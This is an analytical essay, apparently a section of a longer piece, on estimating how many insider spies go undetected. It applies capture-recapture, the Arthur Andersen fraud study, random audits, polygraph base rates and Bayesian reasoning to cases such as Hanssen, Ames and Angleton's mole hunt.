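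The FBI also had information about Hanssen it did not use. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor dismissed it. In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent. The Russians protested to the US government, but the investigation that followed did not identify him. He later searched the FBI's computer system repeatedly for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless there was already an allegation.

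The inspector general's staff think an audit of those searches would have marked Hanssen as someone to investigate. That seems right, since an innocent employee has little reason to look up a Russian drop site. They also report Hanssen's own view that a proper financial disclosure program would have deterred him most. This deserves less weight because it is a convicted spy's account of what he would have done, and he had been willing to take very large risks.

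More generally, cases exposed by foreign sources will almost always make internal checks look bad, because a foreign source can expose only spies who have survived long enough for a foreign service to know about them. Suppose checks stop 80 of 100 spies at the start, and a defector later exposes ten of the other 20. All ten cases would be failures of the checks, and they could look exactly the same if the checks had stopped nobody and the defector had known of only ten spies.

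Foreign sources also can't replace internal checks, because a well-placed spy can betray those sources. According to the FBI's affidavit, Hanssen gave the KGB the names of three of its people who were helping the Americans, to protect himself from exposure. Two of them were executed. Ten of the inspector general's 21 recommendations concern internal security, and another calls for more effort to recruit foreign officers likely to know of spies in American agencies.

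### Can we trust the other side's records?

Foreign records have their own biases. Intelligence officers want to impress their superiors, so they have a reason to describe a friendly acquaintance as an agent. The NSA writes only that the KGB and GRU "claimed" several hundred people in the cables as assets or contacts. Sources exaggerate too. Josephine Truslow Adams, listed in the Wilson Center's index as possibly mentally unbalanced, convinced the leader of the American Communist Party that she was a confidante of the Roosevelts and carried secret messages between him and the president. Such exaggerations make recall look too low, because counterintelligence could not have detected spying that never took place.

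Selective release can have the opposite effect. When the NSA published the Venona translations, it withheld some names to protect people's privacy. Under its *Treatment of names in VENONA translations*, the NSA released a name regardless of context if prosecutors had charged the person with Soviet espionage or the FBI had already released the name in that connection. Other names had to pass a further test. Known suspects were therefore more likely to appear in the published translations than people nobody had heard of. A researcher who calculated recall from the published names alone would get too high a figure, although the NSA later restored some withheld names.

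Defectors choose what information to share, and some cause confusion. A review published by the CIA (2026) describes Richard Kerbaj's book *The Defector* as largely about the disorder that several Soviet defectors caused in American and British intelligence between the 1950s and the early 1970s. A false lead can put innocent people under suspicion and divert investigators from real spies.

The hardest question is whether we can learn anything about the present from a detection rate from the 1940s. Haynes and Klehr call the war years the most aggressive and effective phase of Soviet espionage in America. The Soviet Union was an ally, and thousands of its officers, engineers and technicians came to the United States to collect military aid, including scores of intelligence officers. Serious vetting of government employees began only in 1947. The share of spies who were caught was probably lower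 in those conditions than it is now.

But the ties among spies in the 1940s made them easier to detect. Most were Communists, and many belonged to networks whose members knew one another, so Bentley alone could expose several dozen. The volunteers of the 1980s often acted alone, and a confession from one usually exposed nobody else. To measure what share of recent spies were caught, researchers would need the recent files of the services that ran them, and Haynes and Klehr did not expect the foreign intelligence archives in Moscow to open anytime soon.

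## Can the number of undetected cases be estimated?

Unless a foreign service's files become available, researchers have to infer the number of undetected spies from evidence on their own side. Other fields have made some progress on the same problem. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in a forest from the few they trap, economists have estimated how much corporate fraud goes unnoticed, and tax authorities measure cheating that their normal checks would miss.

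### Two searches of the same group

Capture–recapture goes back at least to the 19th century, according to the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*. In the simplest version, researchers catch some animals, mark them and release them. They then take a second, independent sample and count the marked animals in it.

The same reasoning can be applied to spies. Suppose one team of investigators checks bank records and finds 50 spies. A second team, which knows nothing of the first team's results, checks computer logs and finds 40, of whom ten are also on the first team's list. The second team has therefore found ten of the first team's 50 spies, or 20%. If those 50 were as easy for it to find as any other spies, it has found about 20% of all spies. Its 40 spies are then a fifth of the total, which must be about 200. In general, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ cases,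 with m in common, then

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The two teams know of 80 different spies, so about 120 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is too low when both searches tend to find the same easy cases. Suppose there are again 200 spies, of whom 40 are careless and 160 careful, and each team finds 80% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Each team finds 32 careless spies and eight careful ones, or 40 in all. About 26 people are on both lists, nearly all of them careless, so the formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 26, or about 62 spies. Since the teams have found 54 between them, they would conclude they had missed about eight, when they had missed 146.

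Two independent investigations could easily find the same quickly recruited spies and both miss a long-term infiltrator. Nordic Defence Sector describes a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency of 70 people convicted of spying in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Some were recruited quickly for limited assignments, and the project leader said that whoever hired them did not care whether they got caught.

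The overlap is also too large if the teams share tips. It is too small, and the estimated total too high, if the teams divide the work to avoid each other's cases, or if nobody notices that a real name on one list and a cover name on the other belong to the same person. With three or more searches, statisticians can check whether some pairs overlap more than they should, but no number of searches will reveal spies whom none of them could have found. When the searches favor the same cases, the formula still gives a rough minimum.

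### Companies caught more than once

A company fined for price-fixing usually stays in business, so the authorities can catch it again. Ormosi (2014), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used such repeat offenders to study European cartels and concluded that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms involved. The study's data cover 588 firms caught by the European Commission, and record the years from 1984 to 2009 in which an investigation discovered each firm.

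The gaps between discoveries make an estimate possible. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and again in 1994, the model treats the firm as catchable in 1992, although nobody caught it then. If the Commission caught 100 firms both before and after 1992, and also caught 15 of them in 1992, the chance of catching a firm that year was about 15%. The full model applies this reasoning to all the years together, and also estimates the chance that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next.

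An earlier version, Ormosi's 2011 working paper, covers 492 firms in 110 cases up to 2005. The estimated chance of discovery was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Only about 29% of firms could still be caught in the year after the Commission caught them. In each later year, about 88% of the remaining firms could still be caught. The model can't distinguish between firms that dropped out because they stopped colluding, closed down or became better at hiding.

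Like Bryant and Eckard's 13% to 17%, "fewer than a fifth" is the chance of being caught in a given year. A firm that faced a 15% chance every year for six years would have a 62% chance of being caught at some point. The study also cannot estimate how many cartel firms there are, because this version of capture–recapture uses only firms that the Commission has caught at least once.

Ormosi treats the yearly figures as upper bounds, because firms that nobody has caught are presumably harder to catch. That is reasonable, but the model also has an error that makes its detection estimates too low. Suppose the Commission caught a firm in 1990, the firm joined a new cartel in 1996, and the Commission caught it again in 1998. The model counts the firm as having escaped detection in every year in between, although it may have done nothing wrong for most of that time. The working paper outlines a model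 that would separate years of collusion from years of honest competition, but that model would need much more data, and only 94 of the 492 firms were repeat offenders.

The model also assumes that all firms are equally easy to catch in any given year, apart from the effects of earlier captures, and that catching one firm does not change the chance of catching another. Neither assumption is quite true, since a single raid can expose every member of a cartel. Ormosi tested how far the data departed from these assumptions, found the departure tolerable, and widened the margins of error.

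In a follow-up, Davies and Ormosi estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, which would mean that detected cartels account for at most a third of the harm cartels do. The paper also estimates that detected harm is at most a sixth of the total, but that total includes the harm cartels would have done if enforcement had not deterred them.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

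Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. It audited the energy company Enron, and it collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies had been its clients, and all of them suddenly came under suspicion. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this to estimate the detection share for corporate fraud. Their argument has four steps:

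1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did.
2. After it, investigators of all kinds searched Andersen's former clients much harder. The companies had to hire new auditors, who did not want the blame for old frauds. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were looking for the next Enron.
3. If these searches exposed every fraud, the rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients is the true rate.
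4. Other companies had the same true rate but received more normal scrutiny. The share of fraud that normal scrutiny detects is therefore the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients.

The comparison covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. It includes only frauds that began before November 30, 2001, and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If it included frauds that began later, the two groups would not be comparable, because former Andersen clients knew in 2002 that they were being watched closely and had more reason than other companies to stay honest. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so it could not have deterred frauds that were already under way.

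One measure of misconduct is the restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. Leaving out clerical errors, the totals imply that about 14% of former Andersen clients had a restatement that counted in the comparison, against about 5% of other companies. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a detection share of 0.34. Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation for three other measures:

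| Measure | Cases in the comparison | Detection share | Companies involved in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 | 2.5% |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 41% |
| Securities fraud class actions | 63 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 0.52 | 8% |

The study's best estimate of the share of frauds that are detected is 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two in three go undetected. This estimate combines restatements and auditor-exposed fraud, the two kinds of case that new auditors were most likely to find. The last column of the table uses it for all four measures. For example, between 1998 and 2005 an average of 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives the study's main result,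 that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%.

The detection share of 0.33 is an upper bound because the searches of former Andersen clients surely missed some fraud. An estimated quarter of these clients kept their old audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the searches exposed only 80% of the fraud, the true detection share would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Companies that had never used Andersen also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, so their detection rate overstates the normal one. If 0.33 is too high for these reasons, the estimate that 10% of companies commit fraud is too low.

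### Did Andersen's clients cheat more?

This estimate assumes that Andersen's clients committed fraud about as often as other companies. If they committed it one and a half times as often, they would have had more fraud to expose, and the true detection share could be 50% instead of 33%. Andersen's own criminal conviction naturally raises that suspicion, but it was for obstruction of justice, not bad auditing, and the Supreme Court later overturned it unanimously.

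As with caught spies, the frauds that came to light can't show whether Andersen's clients cheated more than other companies, because clients of a lax auditor might cheat more and get caught less. Dyck and colleagues therefore also used two scores that estimate from a company's published accounts how likely it is to be manipulating them, whether or not anyone has noticed. In 1998–2000, 58.5% of Andersen's clients were above the warning threshold on one score, compared with 62.4% of other companies. On the other score, the figures were 32% and 41%. If anything, Andersen's clients looked slightly more honest.

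Restatements were more common among Andersen's clients in those years (16.4%, compared with 13.7%), but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. If Andersen's clients really did misreport more, the detection share for restatements would be about 0.41 instead of 0.34, and most misreporting would still go undetected.

The most convincing check uses the years from 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded. The authorities and others exposed fraud at about the same rate in both groups during those years. If former Andersen clients had been more dishonest by nature, they should have kept getting caught more often. The result also counts against the idea that the searches only sped up discoveries that would have come anyway, because those clients would then have had fewer frauds left to find.

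Andersen's clients had more debt than other companies, and about 20% of them were utilities, compared with 10% of the others. One earlier study also found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron. But the assumption holds up fairly well, because the results changed little when Dyck and colleagues left out particular industries and regions, and they found no sign of extra fraud among Andersen's clients in Texas.

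Heavy scrutiny can also produce false alarms. A nervous new auditor might restate accounts that the old one could reasonably have defended, and lawyers might be quicker to sue a company with a tainted reputation. Both would make normal detection seem less effective than it was.

### What the study counts as fraud

Fraud legally requires intent, but companies almost always settle these cases before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word loosely and that their cases are alleged frauds. The 10% covers misleading statements or omissions that could lead to a class action settled for at least $3 million. The 41% is broader and includes misreporting that may have had no serious consequences, so it does not mean that two-fifths of large companies committed fraud.

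The class actions include cases that auditors were unlikely to find. For example, shareholders sued Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival auction house, Christie's. The 10% estimate therefore applies a detection share measured on accounting problems to a wider group of offenses. Using the detection share from the class actions themselves, 0.47, would give about 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 because the new auditors could not have exposed all the wider offenses, which makes 0.47 too high. This is a good argument, but it means the 10% estimate rests partly on judgment.

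Other definitions and methods can give very different answers. Dyck and colleagues cite a statistical model by Anastasiia Zakolyukina in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their company's accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. Most of the other studies they cite put the share of companies engaged in fraud or manipulation between 10% and 18%.

### Choosing whom to check at random

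Tax authorities can estimate undetected evasion by auditing taxpayers chosen at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The auditors found almost no cheating on income that employers, banks or others had also reported, but a substantial amount on income that only the taxpayers had reported. Overall evasion was modest because most income had also been reported by others.

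Ordinary audits concentrate on people who look suspicious, so the share of cheats they find does not indicate the share in the population. In the Danish experiment, the auditors examined taxpayers chosen at random, so the results could be applied to taxpayers in general without knowledge of how many cheats the authorities usually miss.

Even a random audit misses some cheating. Someone paid in cash, with no receipts, may pass even a thorough audit. Researchers therefore still have to divide the result by the audit's recall. If a random audit catches 2% of taxpayers cheating but would notice only half of all cheats, the true share is 4%. The US Internal Revenue Service audits random samples of tax returns and adds an allowance for income that its examiners miss.

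Random checks are also familiar in security, but mainly as protection. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes a hypothetical organization that expects an attack by one of its own staff and can choose random audits, tools that detect unusual activity, or training. The audits are meant to make the organization safer, not to count disloyal staff.

### What counterintelligence would need

No public estimate of the number of undetected spies appears to rest on any of these methods, and the figures in circulation have much weaker support. WTOP, a Washington radio station, reported that there are "more than 10,000 spies in Washington," attributing the number to the International Spy Museum. The story gives no method for the count, and it is about foreign nationals who come to steal secrets, most of whom would not be insiders. The claim in the title of Stein (2021), *'Dozens' of Chinese Moles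 in U.S. Intelligence, U.S. expert claims*, comes from Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who specialized in Chinese espionage. He may be right, but others can't check his judgment. The Swedish researchers suspect a significant number of unreported cases in Europe, but the published summary gives no figure.

Former officials have come closest to an estimate by counting damage that nobody can explain. The Intercept (2022) describes the search for a "fourth man," a suspected KGB agent in American intelligence whom investigators never identified. John Lewis, a former assistant director of the FBI, is sure he existed, because there were "unexplained things" that the three known spies could not have caused. This reasoning can show that at least one more spy existed if nothing else explains the losses, such as an intercepted message or a betrayed agent's own mistake.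 It can't give a total, because it misses any spy whose damage went unnoticed or who betrayed the same secrets as a known spy.

To use capture–recapture, an agency would need two searches of the same workforce that shared no leads. Ormosi's version would not work, because a caught spy usually goes to prison and cannot spy again. Elizabeth Bentley's testimony and the Venona cables come close to being two lists of the same spies, but both covered the same networks best. The estimate would also be very unstable, because spies are so rare. If one search found four spies and the other found three, with one spy in common, the formula would give a total of 12. With two in common it would give six, and with none it would give no answer.

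To repeat the Andersen study, researchers would need an event that, for reasons unrelated to loyalty, subjected one group of employees to a much more thorough search. This might happen if a company that performs background checks failed and new investigators re-examined everyone it had cleared. Investigations that target people who already seem suspicious won't work, because researchers could infer little about the rest of the staff from the number of spies found. The NSA ran an investigation of this kind after WikiLeaks published secret American documents in 2010, reinvestigating at least 4,000 employees, according to The Week's *How spy agencies ferret out moles*. It also left out contractors, including Edward Snowden, who later leaked the budget document that described the reinvestigation.

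Even a well-chosen group would probably contain too few spies to support an estimate. The Andersen comparison worked because misreporting was common enough for a few hundred companies to produce dozens of cases. The Federation of American Scientists calls the fraction of cleared employees who are spies, terrorists or leakers "minuscule." Under the assumptions used earlier, between about 1 in 6,400 and 1 in 380,000 people who ever held a clearance became spies. A random audit of 20,000 people, about as many as were audited in Denmark, would be expected to include three spies at most, and probably none. Fewer still would be spying at the time of the audit. If the auditors wrongly suspected one innocent person in 1,000, they would also have about 20 innocent people to clear.

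Anonymous surveys would be cheaper. Joergensen and Hartvigsen (2020), in *Quantify your guestimates*, suggest that armed forces could use them to find out how many security breaches go unreported, much as Denmark surveys the public about unreported crime. This could work for common lapses, such as sharing a password, but not for espionage, even if spies answered honestly. If one person in 10,000 were a spy, and one in 1,000 confessed falsely, by mistake or as a joke, there would be about ten false confessions for every true one.

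Secrecy also hinders outside researchers. Nowrasteh complains that the US government has not released a comprehensive list of even the spies it knows about, and lists of suspects are far more sensitive. An agency could have made its own estimate and kept it secret.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what AI developers can learn from personnel security, states that organizations tend to underestimate how much insider activity there is. This is plausible, but nobody can measure the error without first estimating the true amount. An agency could start with something more common than espionage, such as taking classified papers home. It could estimate how often this happens by searching employees at random as they leave the building, but it would still have to find out how many of the people carrying documents out were spies.

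## When is finding no traitors evidence that there are none?

Most searches for spies find nobody, and an agency then has to decide how reassured to be. Finding nobody is good evidence that there was no spy if the search would very probably have found one, but it means little if the search would probably have missed one. The popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule.

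Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact. If a search never accuses an innocent person, then

P(spy, given that the search found nothing) = P(spy) × (1 − recall) ÷ [P(spy) × (1 − recall) + P(no spy)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 offices have a spy, so each office has a 20% chance of having one. A search that catches 90% of spies finds 180 and misses 20. It finds nothing in 820 offices, 20 of which have a spy, so the chance of a spy in an office where it finds nothing is 2.4%. A search that catches 10% of spies finds only 20. It finds nothing in 980 offices, 180 of which have a spy, so the chance falls only from 20% to 18.4%.

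A failed search multiplies the odds that there is a spy by 1 − recall, whatever those odds were before. Two officials who disagree about how likely spying was can therefore still agree on how much the failed search should lower their odds.

Repeating a weak search helps only if each repeat can catch spies the earlier ones missed. If ten independent searches, each with a recall of 10%, all find nothing, the chance that there is a spy falls from 20% to 8%. But if every search can catch only the same careless tenth of spies, the chance falls to 18.4% after the first search and stays there.

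In September 1987 an FBI task force reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. It had been investigating how Moscow discovered the FBI's two best sources in the KGB, Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FBI controlled its documents so poorly that the task force could not establish who had known about the two men, so it investigated none of the employees who had. A search like that would miss almost any spy, so its result should not have reassured anyone. By then Robert Hanssen, who had known about both men, had been selling secrets to the KGB for almost two years.

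### What a run of clean checks can rule out

An agency that checks many employees and finds no spies can put an upper limit on how common spies are. Suppose that a share p of the workforce are spies, and that the agency checks n people chosen at random, using a check that never misses. The chance that all n checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance is 5% when np is about 3. With 95% confidence, then,

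p is at most about 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the share of traitors is 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so 3,000 clean checks give a limit of 1 in 1,000. The true share could still be higher, but then the chance of 3,000 clean checks in a row would have been less than 5%.

Real checks do miss spies. A check finds one only if the person is a spy and the check works, which has a probability of p × recall. The limit therefore becomes

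p is at most about 3/(n × recall)

Here is what 3,000 clean checks rule out at different levels of recall:

| Recall | Upper limit on the share of spies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 900 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.1% | no limit |

In the last row, even if every employee were a spy, all 3,000 checks would come back clean about 5% of the time. So an agency that has no idea of its recall can't put an upper limit on how many of its employees are spies, however many it checks. It needs good reason to think its recall is above some minimum, though it doesn't need the exact figure. The recall in the formula is an average over all spies, including those whom a foreign service has trained to pass.

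An agency would need about 19,000 clean checks to rule out a rate above 1 in 6,400, the highest of the earlier estimates, even with perfect recall. With a recall of 10%, it would need about 190,000.

### Testing everyone

An agency could avoid sampling altogether by testing its whole workforce. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows why this does not settle the matter when spies are rare. The council, which advises the US government on science, considered an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes ten spies. It assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supports, and compared a sensitive setting, meant to catch most spies, with a strict one, meant to spare loyal employees:

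| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and only about 1 in 200 of them is a spy. At the strict setting, about 1 in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing the strict test is therefore very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, since it lowers the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency could classify 99.9% correctly by passing everyone without a test.

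The total number of failures can't show whether there are any spies. In a workforce of 10,000, about 1,600 people would fail the sensitive test if everyone were loyal, and about 1,606 if ten were spies. Chance alone would often change the total by 30 or more.

The agency would have to investigate everyone who failed the polygraph, and it would find a spy only if the polygraph flagged them and the investigation then identified them. If the polygraph flags 80% of spies and the investigations identify half of those, the agency finds 40% of its spies. In medicine, as the council points out, a more accurate test often follows a crude one, but no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph.

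The recall of 80% is also an assumption, because nobody has a large group of known, active spies on whom to measure it. The council reviewed 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all concerning specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It concluded that accuracy is almost certainly lower in employee screening, where the questions are vaguer, and that trained spies might use countermeasures.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, did take the test while he was spying. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes his polygraph examination in May 1986. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he worked on Soviet operations and worried about being approached in Rome, his next post. The examiner repeated the questions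 and passed him. When the FBI reread the charts in June 1993, it also saw signs of deception in his answers about disclosing secrets, but it already suspected him by then, and suspicion makes such signs easier to see.

A polygraph can still be useful if people fear it. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. The council accepts that polygraphs may deter spies and prompt confessions. But these benefits depend on people believing that the test works, and they don't make a pass stronger evidence that someone isn't a spy.

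After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests of their own staff. The FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. The council's figures show the fear was reasonable. They also suggest a test would have had between a 20% and an 80% chance of flagging Hanssen, though the real chance was probably lower because the assumed accuracy was generous.

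### Suspicions that no search can refute

Some people argue that a really good spy would leave no evidence, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there is no spy, and may even show how good the spy is.

The last step is a mistake for any search that could have found a spy. If finding a spy would raise the probability that there is one, finding nothing must lower it, because the probability before the search has to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example with a recall of 90%, the search had an 18% chance of finding a spy, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 82% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 2.4%. The weighted average is 20%, the probability before the search.

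Someone determined to believe there is a spy can reply that the search had no chance of finding this particular kind. Finding no one then neither weakens nor supports the suspicion, which remains exactly as strong as the evidence that first prompted it.

James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, went beyond that limit. He had some reason to be suspicious at first, because Soviet agents had penetrated British intelligence and a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, told him that there was a mole in the CIA too. In *A Fixation on Moles*, Royden (2011) drew on classified studies by CIA officers, some of whom had worked with Angleton. He writes that Angleton came to believe that the KGB had penetrated the CIA at high levels and was using its moles to help plant false agents on the Americans.

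Believers in this theory could explain away almost any objection. If a new Soviet source contradicted Golitsyn, they could conclude that the KGB had sent the new source to protect the mole. CIA officers suspected one such defector, Yuri Nosenko, of being a plant, and the agency held him prisoner for more than three years before clearing him.

Evidence could still count against the theory, however, because the KGB would have had to give away real secrets to make false agents convincing. The more sources the believers dismissed as plants, and the more valuable the information those sources had supplied, the less sense the supposed plot made. Believers could have decided in advance how much the KGB would plausibly give away, and dropped the theory once the sources had supplied more than that.

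The search harmed innocent officers. Golitsyn had said that the mole's name began with K, and in 1963 Angleton forced out Peter Karlow, a decorated World War II veteran. Karlow secretly received compensation in 1989. According to Deseret News' *20 Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*, the writer David Wise counted more than 120 people whose careers the search damaged or destroyed. The CIA found no moles, and Wise thinks there probably were none. According to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016), Angleton's defenders insist that he protected the agency's operations far more than he harmed them. But a later CIA study found that "mirror reading," its term for the habit of looking for hidden deception in what sources reported, had made it harder to develop new sources during the 1960s.

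Wise is probably right that there was no senior Soviet mole, but the failed search did not show that the CIA was free of spies. Throughout those years, Larry Chin was working for the agency as a translator and spying for China.

### The agents who disappeared

A suspicion of betrayal is easier to test if it predicts something investigators can observe. Spies do harm because foreign governments use what they supply, and that use can leave traces. The clearest example is what happened to the CIA's Soviet agents after June 13, 1985, when Ames gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten important sources.

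That autumn the CIA began to learn that the Soviets had arrested its agents, including three of its best. Edward Lee Howard soon emerged as the obvious culprit. The CIA had fired him in 1983, after he made damaging admissions in a polygraph examination while preparing for a post in Moscow, and he had gone to the KGB in revenge. But Howard had not known about any of those three agents, and by the end of 1985 the division that ran the CIA's Soviet operations realized that he could not explain all the arrests.

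By mid-1988 the CIA had concluded that the KGB had learned of 16 recruited agents in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, but he could not have betrayed the other six.

Agents also get caught through their own mistakes. In early 1986 a senior official reviewed the losses for the CIA's director and found problems in each case that could explain the loss. This explanation is weak because it treats each loss separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the CIA had 20 agents unknown to Howard, and that each had a 10% chance of being caught in a given period through ordinary mistakes. The chance of losing six or more would be about 1%. If a common cause, such as a mole or a broken code, would have made six or more losses 50% likely, the losses multiply the odds of a common cause by about 45. An analyst who had thought a common cause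 5% likely should now think it about 70% likely.

Investigators could not tell from the losses alone which common cause was behind them. The CIA first suspected that the KGB was intercepting its communications, and ran tests in late 1985 to see whether the KGB would react. It did not, but this was evidence against interception only to the extent that the KGB would have reacted if it had been intercepting them. Investigators then spent months in 1987 on the theory that Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. A fellow guard had said so but took it back, and by the end of August most of the investigators had rejected the idea.

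The speed of the arrests also misled CIA experts. They assumed that the KGB would never endanger a valuable mole by arresting everyone he named, so they counted the quick arrests as evidence against a mole, although the arrests actually pointed to one. Ames later said that his handlers had recognized the danger and regretted it, but thought that their political leaders felt they had little choice.

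The KGB then tried to supply other explanations. It spread word that Howard was to blame, made arrested agents appear to be free, and in June 1988 had an officer tell the CIA that carelessness had exposed five of them. American investigators saw through some of these tricks but came no closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a human source. Inferring a secret from a known deception differs from Angleton's reasoning if the deception would have been less likely without the secret. But the KGB might have used the same tricks to hide that it had broken a code.

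Agents who survived were also informative. Early in 1986 the CIA severely restricted access to its Soviet cases, and its new agents seemed safe. Some officials later concluded that the problem, whatever it had been, was over. But the new agents would also have seemed safe if the spy had changed jobs, and Ames had left for full-time language training in October 1985. Someone who had known about many of the surviving agents was a less likely suspect, but the CIA's task force never systematically compared the agents who survived with those who were lost.

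The losses pointed to a spy more than eight years before the FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, but they did not identify him. A joint CIA and FBI report in March 1993 still presented him as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases. His wealth set him apart from the others. In November 1989 a colleague had reported that he was living beyond his means, and an investigator found that he had bought a house for $540,000 with no sign of a mortgage. The inquiry stalled two months later, when the investigator left for a training course and nobody took over the work.

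False alarms had also slowed the search. In 1988 the same investigator, the only one assigned to the losses, had spent a year investigating another employee who did badly on polygraphs and lived beyond his or her salary. The extra money came from a spouse's inheritance. When an agency has few investigators, the time they use on innocent suspects makes them less likely to find a traitor.

### Losses that Ames could not explain

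Ames's arrest explained most of the losses of 1985, but it left other leaks unexplained. Someone had exposed Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who worked for the Americans, before Ames began spying. According to the writer Pete Earley, this was one of the main reasons the FBI suspected a second traitor. Someone had also warned Felix Bloch, an American diplomat, that he was under investigation for spying. The FBI correctly concluded that there was another spy.

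The FBI went wrong when it tried to identify the spy. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the betrayal of the Bloch case led the FBI to Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whose work had exposed Bloch. The inspector general's staff consider Kelley an understandable first suspect, given what the FBI knew then. But the FBI had decided early on that the spy worked for the CIA, and during the whole search for the man who turned out to be Hanssen, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

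If investigators leave the guilty person off their list, each person they clear makes the remaining suspects look guiltier than they should. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the spy works outside the CIA and a 5% chance that the spy is any given one of ten CIA officers. If investigators clear nine of the officers, the chance that the tenth is guilty rises only to about 9%, because the chance that the spy works elsewhere has risen to about 91%. Investigators who had assumed from the start that the spy was one of the ten would now be certain that the tenth was guilty.

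An extensive investigation of Kelley also produced no conclusive evidence of espionage. That should have reduced suspicion of him, especially because the investigation was so thorough. Instead the FBI became convinced he was guilty, partly because some of his behavior seemed suspicious and partly because it believed an objective, scientific process had singled him out. It sent the Justice Department a 70-page report asking whether prosecutors could charge him. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers had serious doubts.

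The investigation lasted four years, according to CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*. The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* recounts that in August 1999 FBI agents took Kelley into an interrogation room and told him they knew what he had been doing. The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011) reports that he was also followed, suspended and warned that he might face a capital charge. The FBI cleared him only after the KGB's file had led it to Hanssen.

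Each time investigators catch a spy, they also have to reassess which losses remain unexplained. The claim that a "fourth man" spied for Moscow alongside Howard, Ames and Hanssen depends partly on old leads that pointed to a senior CIA officer. Sulick, Webb and Kelton (2023), in *The Fourth Man*, reply that the main lead belonged to an investigation code-named GRAYSUIT, which established in 2000 that the spy was Hanssen. The CIA officers who still believe in a fourth man had retired by then. The three critics are former heads of CIA counterintelligence who had access to secret details, but they acknowledge in an article for FBI Studies (2023) that they can't publish all of them. Their explanation removes one important reason to believe in a fourth man, but it does not by itself account for every loss that others have found puzzling.

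### Betrayals that leave no trace

Much spying has no visible effects. For example, Hanssen gave the KGB American plans for nuclear war, but no such war took place, so the Soviets never had a reason to use the plans in a way the Americans could have noticed.

A foreign service can also choose not to act on what it learns. If the KGB had left the agents Ames named free and fed them false information, the CIA might have noticed only that their reports were getting worse. The inspector general's first recommendation after Hanssen's arrest was a permanent FBI unit to look into such cases, including operations that had become less productive for no apparent reason. The unit would detect less obvious signs of a traitor, but operations also become less productive for innocent reasons.

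When two spies do the same damage, catching one can hide the other. Ames betrayed Martynov and Motorin in June 1985, and Hanssen betrayed them again in October. Once the FBI had caught Ames, the arrests of Martynov and Motorin no longer seemed to need another explanation.

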